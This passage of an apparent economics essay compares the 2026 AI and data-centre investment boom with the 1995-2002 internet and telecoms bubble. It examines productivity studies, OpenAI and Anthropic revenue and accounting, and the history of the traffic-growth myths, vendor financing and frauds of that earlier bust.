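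In July 2026, *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* (Gearino, 2026) described the rising forecasts and the growing opposition as being on a collision course. New York has considered a one-year ban on building large data centres, and at least nine states have considered withdrawing tax breaks. In November, American voters backed limits on data centres.

A ban in one state may send a developer to another. But if enough places refuse new data centres, the industry will use less electricity than forecast even if demand for AI is strong. Sites that already have permits and power would become more valuable, while suppliers that had counted on new construction would lose orders.

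## Which claims about AI have held up?

New data centres and power stations will pay for themselves only if customers find AI useful enough to keep buying it. Promoters of AI make claims about what it can do, how much it raises productivity and how much money it earns. These claims need separate tests, because a model may solve a famous mathematical problem without making office workers more productive, and a product can have a billion users while its maker loses money.

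### What AI can do

After ChatGPT appeared, most people discounted companies' claims about AI's abilities too heavily, though some discounting was reasonable because AI researchers had been promising too much since the 1950s. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders, who had the most to gain from optimism, were only slightly too optimistic.

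Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. They reached 94% by September.

The company leaders may still have been hyping AI, because a claim can go beyond the evidence available at the time and later turn out to be right. All the forecasts also covered the same 18 months of fast progress, which favoured anyone who habitually guesses high.

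AI's most striking results have been in mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which a foundation had offered a $1 million prize. Its computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's credit for the method, but he was also working with AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

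Results like these are weak evidence of how well AI can do routine office work, where no computer can check the answer. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI is a small organisation, and few companies do the same kind of work. Still, an investor who assumes that a model able to settle Navier–Stokes can also replace a research assistant is going beyond the evidence.

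### More code, but not much more software

Programming is the best place to look for effects on output, because programmers use AI heavily and their tools record what they do. The clearest early evidence comes from experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave randomly chosen developers an AI assistant that suggested code as they typed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined the results for 4,867 developers and found that those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, though the data are consistent with a true effect anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

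Later tools can write whole programs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that a colleague reviews before it is added. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. New recruits don't explain the increase, because the average rose slightly more among the 246 developers who were active in both periods. How much developers used AI accounted for most of the increase, and the order itself for very little.

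However, the company had chosen pull requests as its target, and developers who know managers are counting them can split one change into two. The share of changes that colleagues later undid did not rise, which is reassuring about quality but doesn't rule out splitting. Reviews also took roughly 12% longer on average after developers adopted AI, and reviewers wrote about 40% more comments on each change after the order.

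A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), measured software releases as well as coding activity. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared developers who started using AI with similar ones who hadn't. Commits, the individual changes that a developer saves, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work alone. But the 180% increase in commits came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases of finished software, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer teaches.

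IT Brew reports that when developers worked alongside AI agents, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Quoting the 741% as a productivity gain is therefore an enormous exaggeration, although the number is accurate.

Demirer and his colleagues blame human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and approve it. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple formula with that elasticity, and with equal weights chosen here for illustration, is

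Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

In this model, the work that AI does or speeds up, the work that only people do, and finished output all start at 1. If the AI work rises by 180% to 2.8 and the human-only work stays the same, output rises to just 1.24. Even unlimited AI work would raise it only to 1.26. Output can grow beyond that if people get faster at their part or hand some of it to AI.

Releasing more software does not necessarily create more value. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. People have limited time for apps, so a new one may simply take users from an old one. These results exclude software that companies write for themselves, which may account for some of the benefit.

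National statistics don't support claims that AI has already transformed the productivity of the whole economy. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, but it doesn't show whether AI is helping. If programming made up 2% of the economy and became 30% more productive in a year, it would add 0.6 percentage points to national growth, which ordinary swings in the figures could easily hide.

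### The report that 95% of companies got nothing

Sceptics have circulated an equally doubtful figure. In July 2025 Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab, published *The GenAI Divide*. According to Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), its main finding was that 95% of organisations were seeing no return on $30–40 billion of spending on generative AI.

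The report uses the 95% figure and its complement, 5%, to measure several things. In one place, it reports that 95% of organisations get zero return. In another, only 5% of "integrated AI pilots" are "extracting millions in value", and in a third, only 5% of custom-built tools reach everyday use. A trial that saves a company $200,000 a year would not count among the pilots extracting millions, even though its return isn't zero.

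The sample was small and was not a random selection of companies. The researchers held 52 interviews, collected 153 survey responses from senior managers they met at conferences, and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. Fortune (2025), in a widely read story about the report, instead cited 150 interviews and 350 survey responses.

A project counted as a success only if it moved beyond the trial stage with measurable targets and showed a financial return six months after the trial. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute objected that this definition leaves out other benefits, such as greater efficiency or keeping more customers. Six months is also short for a project that changes how a department works. Still, companies that have spent millions should eventually be able to say what they got for it.

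Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) traced the 95% to a chart about tools built for a specific task. The chart showed that 60% of companies had looked into these tools, 20% had run a trial and 5% had put them to use. If all those percentages refer to the same companies, one trial in four succeeded and 75% failed. The same chart showed 40% of companies successfully using general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. The report's deployment rates, as given by BigDATAwire, are even harder to reconcile with the headline, since projects with an outside partner reached deployment about 67% of the time and those built in-house 33%.

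BigDATAwire also mentions concerns about the project's commercial ties. NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it stood to gain if companies decided that existing tools were inadequate. The report does support the claim that in early 2025 many companies couldn't point to a measured profit from specialised AI tools. That is believable, but it is much weaker than the claim that 95% of companies got nothing, and the tools have changed a great deal since.

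### Can businesses absorb AI as fast as it improves?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect a slow start at companies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing better AI methods from developing products, from individuals deciding to use them, and from the slower process of reorganising whole industries around them. Laboratories can speed up invention, but a hospital still has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A tool that is right 95% of the time may score very well on a benchmark and still be useless for a job in which someone has to check every answer.

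"AI as Normal Technology" also distinguishes trying a product from depending on it. It cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but the technology was involved in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. If the paper is right, forecasters could be correct about AI's abilities and still be years too early about its effect on the economy. That would be a serious problem for anyone repaying a loan on chips that become outdated in five years.

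The usual reply is that AI differs from earlier technologies because customers need no new wiring or machinery, and a capable agent can do part of the reorganising itself. Business spending partly supports this. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year on 30 September 2026, compared with 950 a year before. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its "net revenue retention" at about 900%, which means a typical group of existing customers was spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Companies seldom increase spending that quickly on something they are only trying out.

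Yet 11,900 customers are a small part of the world economy, and buying AI doesn't guarantee that they get more done. The GitHub study fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since people were the bottleneck even in an industry with few regulators and a workforce that likes new tools. But it also gives their critics some support, because the gain in releases rose from 20% with agents that work alongside developers to 30% with those that work alone. Better AI did lead to more finished software, though releases grew much less than the amount of code.

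### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Revenue has exceeded most expectations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and Anthropic's stock-market filing allow a comparison of the two companies for the three months to September 2026. Anthropic's accounts are unaudited, and OpenAI's figures come from press reports of what it told investors.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
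|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
| Multiple of revenue a year earlier | 2.6 to 3 | 12 |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| The same margin in the second quarter | −150% | 19% |

OpenAI's margin improved because its sales grew faster than its loss. 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, reports that sales to businesses doubled in three months while consumer sales grew by 20%, and each now makes up about half the total. The loss still rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. These figures imply that OpenAI added about $3.3 billion of quarterly revenue and $4 billion of quarterly costs. To grow out of its losses, a company must eventually add more revenue than costs.

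OpenAI has customers it could charge more. Nearly 100 million people, about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it, and OpenAI has begun showing advertisements to others. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that Sam Altman once called advertising a last resort.

Anthropic had a net loss of more than $80 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Nearly all of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it owed the lenders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, therefore considers Anthropic profitable. Its cash flow supports that view. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that operations brought in $3.93 billion in those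 six months and that free cash flow was about $3.45 billion.

Anthropic's results got a little worse in the third quarter, when it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company blamed $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs more than capacity under long contracts, and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Its adjusted profit excludes both the donation charge and the shares it gives staff as pay. Excluding the donations is reasonable, but the shares are a real cost to other shareholders. With only the donations excluded, Anthropic had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, a margin of 8%.

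The cost of computing matters most for the future. Tully reports that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in late 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, which would lower its earnings per dollar spent to roughly $1.70. If that drop came mostly from expensive short-term rentals, it should reverse as cheaper capacity becomes available.

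That cheaper capacity comes with obligations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that by 10 November Anthropic had agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expected to incur $451.6 billion of it by the end of 2030. That averages about $106 billion a year through 2030, well above the $68 billion a year it was earning at its third-quarter pace. The gap doesn't look very large for a company whose sales grew twelvefold in a year, but if growth stopped, Anthropic could not simply cut its costs to match. Tully found that 70% of the $630 billion in seven large contracts is non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay for $441 billion of capacity whether or not it uses it.

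### How annualized revenue can mislead

AI developers often advertise annualized revenue, which is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year. Suppose a company earns $1 billion in January and its sales grow by 10% every month. In December it earns $2.85 billion and can announce annualized revenue of $34 billion, although it took in $21 billion over the year. As a forecast for the next year, $34 billion would be right if monthly sales stayed at December's level, which is one of the less likely outcomes for a fast-growing company. It is far too low if growth continues at the same pace, and too high if customers were only testing the product in December.

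Anthropic reported annualized revenue of $81 billion at the end of October. Multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four gives $68 billion. Both figures can be correct, because October came after the quarter and sales were still rising. In the filing that announced the $81 billion figure, Anthropic also warned that growth might slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*.

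Accounting choices can make an even bigger difference. In September 2026 news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion, but in October it turned out to be about $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the higher figure was an attempt to show investors what OpenAI's revenue would be under Anthropic's accounting method. When a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales.

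Suppose a customer pays $100, of which the cloud company keeps $20, and serving the customer costs $70. The developer makes $10. Under Anthropic's method, it would report $100 in sales and a 10% margin. Under OpenAI's, it would report $80 and a 12.5% margin. An investor who values companies at a multiple of sales would pay a quarter more for the company reporting $100, although the two businesses are identical. The difference in methods also exaggerates Anthropic's lead. If the proportions for September applied to the whole quarter, OpenAI's $10 billion would be about $14 billion by Anthropic's method, compared with Anthropic's $17 billion.

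Superforecasters underestimated OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. According to Todd, they expected the two companies to have a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. With OpenAI's lower figure, the total was about $131 billion by the end of October. If Anthropic's figure were reduced by the same proportion as OpenAI's, the total would still be about $108 billion.

### Cheaper tasks and thinner margins

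The cost of getting AI to a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, which Epoch AI published in September 2026. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell faster, dropping 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. Estimates vary a lot with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another.

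If prices fall 13-fold in a year, work that costs a customer $1 million today would cost about $77,000 next year. This makes many more uses worthwhile, such as checking every invoice instead of a sample. But the seller needs to sell 13 times as much work to earn the same revenue, and competition makes it hard to keep prices up. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best freely downloadable models that can run on a home computer were a year or less behind the leading models, so a developer that stopped improving its models would soon be competing with something almost free. Developers also undercut their own products. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September 2026, and before the end of the month the company was selling a model that matched Astra on one programming test at about a fifth of the cost per task.

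Falling prices have so far hurt Anthropic's revenue surprisingly little. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Without them, sales would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Many customers evidently spend what they save on harder tasks or newer models. Better software and chips also reduce a developer's cost of serving each request.

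This gives developers a strong reason to keep training new models, since they can charge the most for the newest ones. But training is expensive, and developers have only a short time to earn the money back before something cheaper matches each model. If customers decide that a slightly older model is good enough, they'll keep the benefit of AI and pay much less for it, while the developers will still owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computing.

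## What happened in the internet and telecoms boom of 1995 to 2002?

In the late 1990s investors correctly predicted that the internet would change how people shop, work and communicate, but many still lost most of their money. They were financing two booms at once, one in the shares of internet companies, such as online shops and search sites, and one in telecoms, where companies borrowed heavily to lay cable for the traffic they expected. The booms supported each other because internet companies spent investors' money on lines and equipment, and excitement about their shares made forecasts of enormous traffic easier to believe.

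The Nasdaq Composite, the index that included most of the new internet companies, rose nearly sevenfold in just over five years and then lost 78%. It took 15 years to get back to its peak.

| Date | Nasdaq Composite at close | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1994 | 752 | |
| End of 1998 | 2,193 | +192% |
| 10 March 2000 | 5,049 | +130% |
| End of 2000 | 2,471 | −51% |
| 9 October 2002 | 1,114 | −55% |
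| 23 April 2015 | 5,056 | +354% |

### Shares in companies without profits

Netscape, which made a web browser, listed its shares on 9 August 1995. It had been selling software for less than a year and had no record of steady profits, but its shares rose from an issue price of $28 to $58.25 on their first day of trading. Hundreds of companies followed. *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares* (Schultz, 2006) studies 456 internet companies that listed in the United States between 1996 and 2000. In this market, companies' shares gained 74% in the ten days around adopting a ".com" name, and flattering news coverage explained very little of the rise in share prices.

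Ofek and Richardson (2003) found in *DotCom Mania* that shares in internet companies that listed between January 1998 and April 2000 rose an average of 96% on their first day. The median gain was 125% in the half of these listings with the smallest proportion of large trades, and 27% in the other half. Large trades usually come from institutions, so small investors seem to have paid the highest prices.

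Most of these companies had no profits, so analysts often compared them by their number of visitors or page views. Suppose a website with 100 million page views a month has a market value of $1 billion, or $10 per monthly view. By the same standard, a new site with 20 million monthly views is worth $200 million. If advertisers pay $20 per thousand views, the new site's sales are $4.8 million a year, and its valuation is about 42 times sales. If advertising rates fall to $5, the same valuation is about 167 times sales, even though the number of views has not changed.

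The comparison also assumes that the first site's price was right. Many of the advertisers were themselves internet start-ups spending investors' money, so advertising rates depended partly on share prices.

Many of the businesses were growing very fast. Amazon's sales rose from less than $16 million in 1996 to $148 million in 1997, according to the US Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998). But in earlier work, Ofek and Richardson had calculated that to justify their share prices, internet companies would have to increase their earnings several times as fast as the fastest-growing 2% of companies had over the previous 40 years. A few companies might have managed that, but a whole industry was very unlikely to. Amazon's share price fell by more than 90% in the crash, although the company eventually became one of the most valuable in the world.

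### Few shares to trade, then many more

Internet companies typically sold only a small part of their shares when they listed, with a median of 18.2% in Schultz's sample. Founders, staff and early investors held most of the rest under lock-up agreements, which usually barred them from selling for six months. A few enthusiastic buyers could therefore set the price of the whole company.

Schultz calculates that about 15% of the publicly held shares were sold each day, so the average buyer kept them for about seven trading days. The economist John Cochrane argued that these buyers knowingly paid more than the shares' long-run value because they planned to own them for only a few days.

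Pessimists had trouble betting against internet companies because locked-up shares were not available to borrow. Ofek and Richardson obtained a large broker's lending terms for February 2000, and 46% of the internet shares were among the tenth of all shares that were hardest to borrow. Institutions held a median of 26% of an internet company's shares, compared with 40% for other companies. But some sophisticated investors had large holdings. Internet companies made up 52% of the American shares that Yale University reported holding.

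Then the lock-ups began to expire. In the months before a lock-up ended, fewer than one insider per company sold shares each month, usually with the underwriter's permission, compared with about four afterwards. By the summer of 2000, almost $300 billion of internet shares had become free to sell. Ofek and Richardson's index of internet shares, which started at 100 at the end of 1997, fell from 1,030 on 1 March 2000 to 430 on 30 April. They argue that the bubble burst because a large group of less optimistic owners could now sell.

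Schultz disagrees that newly unlocked shares caused the crash. Between 10 March and 17 April 2000, internet shares lost 58% of their value, or almost $700 billion. Shares in companies whose insiders still could not sell fell further than the others, when they should have fallen less if unlocked shares were the cause. The number of lock-ups expiring on a given day also had almost no effect on how internet shares as a group performed that day.

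Schultz's evidence is strong against the simplest version of the lock-up theory but weaker against the idea, which Ofek and Richardson also suggest, that insiders' selling at some companies made people doubt all the others. Lock-ups clearly did affect individual companies. Schultz found that shares underperformed the market by about 7 percentage points in the six days up to the end of a lock-up.

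Investors had other reasons to sell. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, had been raising interest rates since June 1999, which reduced the present value of profits expected many years later. Many internet companies were also running out of cash and needed to sell more shares to cover their losses, which they could no longer do once prices fell. Pets.com, an online pet shop, listed on the stock market in February 2000 and announced in November that it was closing.

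### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Telecoms companies based their plans on a statistic that was about two years out of date. *The Emerging Digital Economy*, published on 15 April 1998, states that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". According to TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), the footnote cites a phone interview with someone at JD Power, a market research firm. The report also credits the estimate to UUNET, the internet network owned by the telephone company WorldCom. In a 2010 message to a mailing list for network engineers, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko traced the UUNET reference to a paper by the software company Inktomi, which credited Mike O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist.

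The Associated Press reported the figure as something "the government said", although it was an estimate from a company that sold internet capacity. The Newtown Bee's *Internet Info for Real People* (1998) said quotations from the report were ricocheting through the media.

The estimate had once been roughly right. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, found that traffic grew by an average of about tenfold a year over 1995 and 1996. In 1997 growth slowed to about 100% a year, the same rate as in the early 1990s.

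According to another of Odlyzko's messages, when O'Dell and John Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's internet business, talked about doubling, they usually meant the capacity of UUNET's own network, but listeners thought they meant traffic on the whole internet. In early 1998 Sidgmore said that WorldCom's internet revenue was doubling each year while the capacity of UUNET's links grew tenfold. UUNET had not cut its prices, so Coffman and Odlyzko concluded that if both figures were right, something unusual must be happening. One possibility was that the company was adding capacity much faster than customers were paying for it.

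UUNET's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, was less careful. In September 2000 he said that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko found similar claims from Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, and from James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3. Crowe used the claim to tell financial analysts that the supply of fibre could not possibly keep up with demand.

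### How wrong it was

A quantity that doubles every 100 days doubles 3.65 times in a year, so it grows by a factor of

2^(365/100) ≈ 12.6

Odlyzko's measurements suggested that traffic grew by a factor of about 2 a year. The gap widens every year because growth compounds. The table uses his estimates of monthly traffic on the main American internet networks, in terabytes (trillions of bytes). The last column starts from the middle of his range for 1997.

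| December | Estimated traffic | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 3,250 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 41,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 512,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 6.4 million |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 81 million |

By the end of 2001, the claim was too high by a factor of almost 1,500. Odlyzko's ranges are wide because most network companies kept their traffic figures secret, but even doubling his estimates would barely change the comparison.

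Anyone could have checked the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months without inside information. Odlyzko started from the end of 1994, when the American government still funded the main network and published its traffic figures. If traffic had doubled every three months from then until the end of 2000, each of a generously estimated 500 million users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most people had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

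Many engineers knew the figure was false. In his *Summary on Internet traffic growth myths* (2010), Odlyzko reported that industry veterans at large networks told him they had been sure of this by the late 1990s, but some didn't want to embarrass a colleague in public. Genuity, a smaller network company, kept quiet because admitting to slower growth might have made it seem to be losing customers to rivals.

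The claim also helped people win budgets. At the end of 2000 Odlyzko, who worked for AT&T, told managers in its internet business that total internet traffic was only doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so its market share was rising quickly. Many managers seemed disappointed. They had been able to demand more money by arguing that AT&T was falling behind.

### Why so much fibre stayed dark

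Optical fibre carries data as pulses of light. During the boom, engineers learned to send many colours of light down the same strand, each carrying its own stream of data. Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (2002) estimates that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, companies increased the miles of long-distance fibre in the United States about fivefold, while better equipment increased each strand's capacity about a hundredfold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

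Demand grew so little because the internet was still a small part of the network. The growth rates that Odlyzko and Coffman had estimated for the end of 1997 are enough to account for the fourfold increase. Odlyzko blames the overbuilding on people who exaggerated the growth of internet traffic and then applied the exaggerated rate to telephone calls and companies' private data lines.

| Use of the long-distance network | Size at the end of 1997 (total = 100) | Yearly growth | Size after four years |
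|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Companies' private data lines | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Public internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, that row alone would have reached about 248,000, and the whole network would have needed to be some 2,500 times its original size. Someone who believed the claim could conclude that the industry was building too little even as it overbuilt, increasing capacity 500-fold.

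By the end of 2001, potential capacity had grown about 125 times as much as demand. Even if demand had then doubled every year and nobody had laid another cable, it would have taken seven years to catch up. An article quoted in Columbia University's collection on internet growth cites estimates that as little as 3% of fibre was in use, and a research firm's view that perhaps only 14% of the fibre across the Atlantic would ever be needed.

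The 3% figure exaggerates the waste. Digging a trench costs much more than adding strands to the cable, so a sensible company lays more fibre than it needs and leaves the spare strands "dark", without the expensive equipment that sends light through them. But several companies dug trenches along the same routes, and each had borrowed money that it could repay only with revenue from new traffic.

### Suppliers that lent to their customers

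After Congress opened local telephone markets to competition in 1996, hundreds of new companies wanted equipment but had little money. Lucent, Nortel, Cisco and other equipment makers lent them money to buy it, a form of circular financing known as vendor financing.

Suppose a supplier sells equipment for $100 million that cost $60 million to make, and lends the customer the whole price. It reports a gross profit of $40 million. If the customer goes bankrupt and the supplier recovers $14 million, it writes off the other $86 million. The supplier loses $46 million on the whole deal, but the profit may have appeared in one year's accounts and the write-off in a later one.

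Nortel gave $150 million of credit to NETtel, a small telephone company that filed for bankruptcy in October 2000. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reports that the highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million, which makes a recovery of about 14% realistic. Cisco had extended $180 million of credit to ICG Communications, which also went bankrupt.

Lending let suppliers keep growing when their best customers hesitated. CNNMoney's *Lucent warns on 4Q* (2000) reported that large telephone companies were slow to adopt Lucent's optical equipment, and that smaller companies with doubtful credit had bought much of it. A supplier that refused to lend risked losing the sale to one that would. A McKinsey consultant quoted in Peterson's *Vendor finance* called the lending "rational to some extent" for that reason.

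Estimates of Lucent's lending vary because they use different dates and definitions. eWeek reports $5.7 billion of commitments in 2000. Lucent's accounts, as quoted in a *Lucent Technologies Research Report*, give up to $6.7 billion at the end of September that year, and Treasury & Risk (2002) puts the total at more than $8 billion at one point. Nortel's commitments were $4.1 billion at the end of 2000. Customers had not drawn all this money, which limited the suppliers' losses, but the suppliers expected to lose most of what they had lent. The figures below come from Lucent Technologies' *Annual Report 2002* (2002) and Nortel Networks' *Form 10-K* for 2003.

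| Supplier and date | Loans to customers outstanding | Amount set aside for losses | Share of loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent, September 2001 | $3.0 billion | $2.1 billion | 70% |
| Lucent, September 2002 | $1.1 billion | $0.95 billion | 86% |
| Nortel, December 2002 | $1.12 billion | $0.82 billion | 74% |

Lucent charged $4 billion against its profits for bad debts and customer loans over financial years 2000 to 2002. Nortel took a charge of $767 million in 2001 for unpaid bills and customer loans, Tech Monitor reported.

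Bad loans to customers were a fairly small part of the equipment suppliers' losses. Lucent's continuing businesses lost $26 billion in 2001 and 2002, including $3.5 billion, or about 13%, from bad debts and customer loans. Most of the rest came from the collapse in orders. Lucent's revenue fell by 57% in two years, and it had to write down unsold stock, close operations and admit that companies it had bought were worth far less than it had paid. Nortel lost about $27 billion in 2001 on revenue of $17.5 billion, according to IT Business. Vendor financing also contributed to the losses in a way that the bad-debt figures don't capture, because it had helped to inflate the sales that suppliers used to plan their factories and staffing.

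A financially strong company could survive lending to its customers. Nokia had €1.1 billion of long-term customer loans at the end of 2001 and had promised almost €3 billion more, mostly for mobile networks, but it still made a net profit of €2.2 billion that year.

Pressure to report sales also led to misconduct. The SEC accused nine Lucent executives and employees of offering customers undisclosed side deals, or failing to disclose them, in at least ten transactions in the 2000 financial year. American courts later found that Lucent had pushed Winstar, a customer it was financing, to buy equipment before Winstar needed it so that Lucent could report the revenue.

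Lucent had revenue of $38.3 billion and 153,000 employees in 1999, according to Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*. By 2006 it had shrunk to revenue of $8.8 billion and 29,800 employees, and its French rival Alcatel took it over that December.

### A good company at a bad price

Cisco made the equipment that directs data around the internet, and it was in much better financial shape than most of its customers. In the year to July 2000 it had sales of $18.9 billion and a profit of $2.7 billion. Its shares closed at a record $80.06, adjusted for share splits, on 27 March 2000. That briefly made it the world's most valuable company, at about $555 billion.

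When telecoms companies stopped buying, Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory and made a loss in its 2001 financial year. It soon returned to profit and kept growing, but by October 2002 its shares had fallen below $9. They did not close above their 2000 record until 10 December 2025.

Investors had expected far more growth from Cisco than even a successful company could deliver. Cisco earned 36 cents a share in the year to July 2000, so investors at the peak were paying $222 for each dollar of annual profit. In the year to July 2025 it earned $2.55 a share, seven times as much, but the share price was about the same as at the peak, so investors were paying about $31 for each dollar of profit.

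Cisco's shareholders received dividends from 2011, but consumer prices rose by about 90% between the share price records of 2000 and 2025, so $80 bought much less in 2025. Cisco had also bought back many of its own shares, so the whole company was worth about $315 billion when the share price recovered, well below its value in 2000.

### The bust and what it left behind

The American economy was in recession from March to November 2001. Companies cut their investment sharply, especially in computers and telecoms equipment, and the attacks of 11 September did further damage. The Federal Reserve lowered its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during the year. The recession was mild by historical standards, but unemployment, which was 4.3% in March 2001, kept rising after it ended and reached 6.3% in June 2003.

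Many of the new telecoms companies failed. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of about $12 billion. WorldCom followed in July, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

WorldCom had been hiding its costs. It paid other companies to carry its calls and data, and part of this money went on lines it had leased for traffic that never came. These payments were running costs, which should have reduced profit immediately, but WorldCom recorded billions of dollars of them as capital expenditure. If a company pays $1 billion in rent but records it as the purchase of an asset with a ten-year life, its first year's profit falls by only $100 million. WorldCom's false accounting eventually totalled about $11 billion, and a court sentenced its former chief executive, Bernie Ebbers, to 25 years in prison.

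Qwest, another network builder, had inflated its revenue partly by swapping capacity with other companies. Each side of a swap recorded a sale, although neither had gained a paying customer. Qwest paid a $250 million penalty in 2004 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Jack Grubman, a Wall Street analyst who had called companies rich in network capacity "good values at any price", paid $15 million in 2003 and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry.

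The cables still worked, and they became very cheap. In 2003 a Singaporean company paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, which valued the business at about $400 million. An owner who paid so little can charge low prices and still make a profit, because the original shareholders and lenders have already absorbed the cost of building the network.

Cheap long-distance capacity did not give people fast internet connections at home. Odlyzko calculated in December 2002 that carrying a broadband household's data across the main networks would cost about $3 a month, and that most of the expense was in the local connections at either end. Telephone and cable companies took years to upgrade those connections. Once enough homes had broadband, companies could afford to send them video. YouTube opened in 2005 and Netflix began streaming films in 2007, when long-distance capacity was still cheap,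 partly because investors had paid for so much of it during the boom.

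## What do railways, electricity and earlier AI booms add?

Telecoms companies in the 1990s laid cable for traffic that did not come. British railway companies had made much the same mistake 150 years earlier, spending far more relative to the size of the economy. Railways in Britain and America also show how much the damage from a bust depends on who paid for the construction and whether they borrowed the money. The AI booms of the 1960s and 1980s ended in disappointment but did little harm outside the field.

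### Britain's Railway Mania

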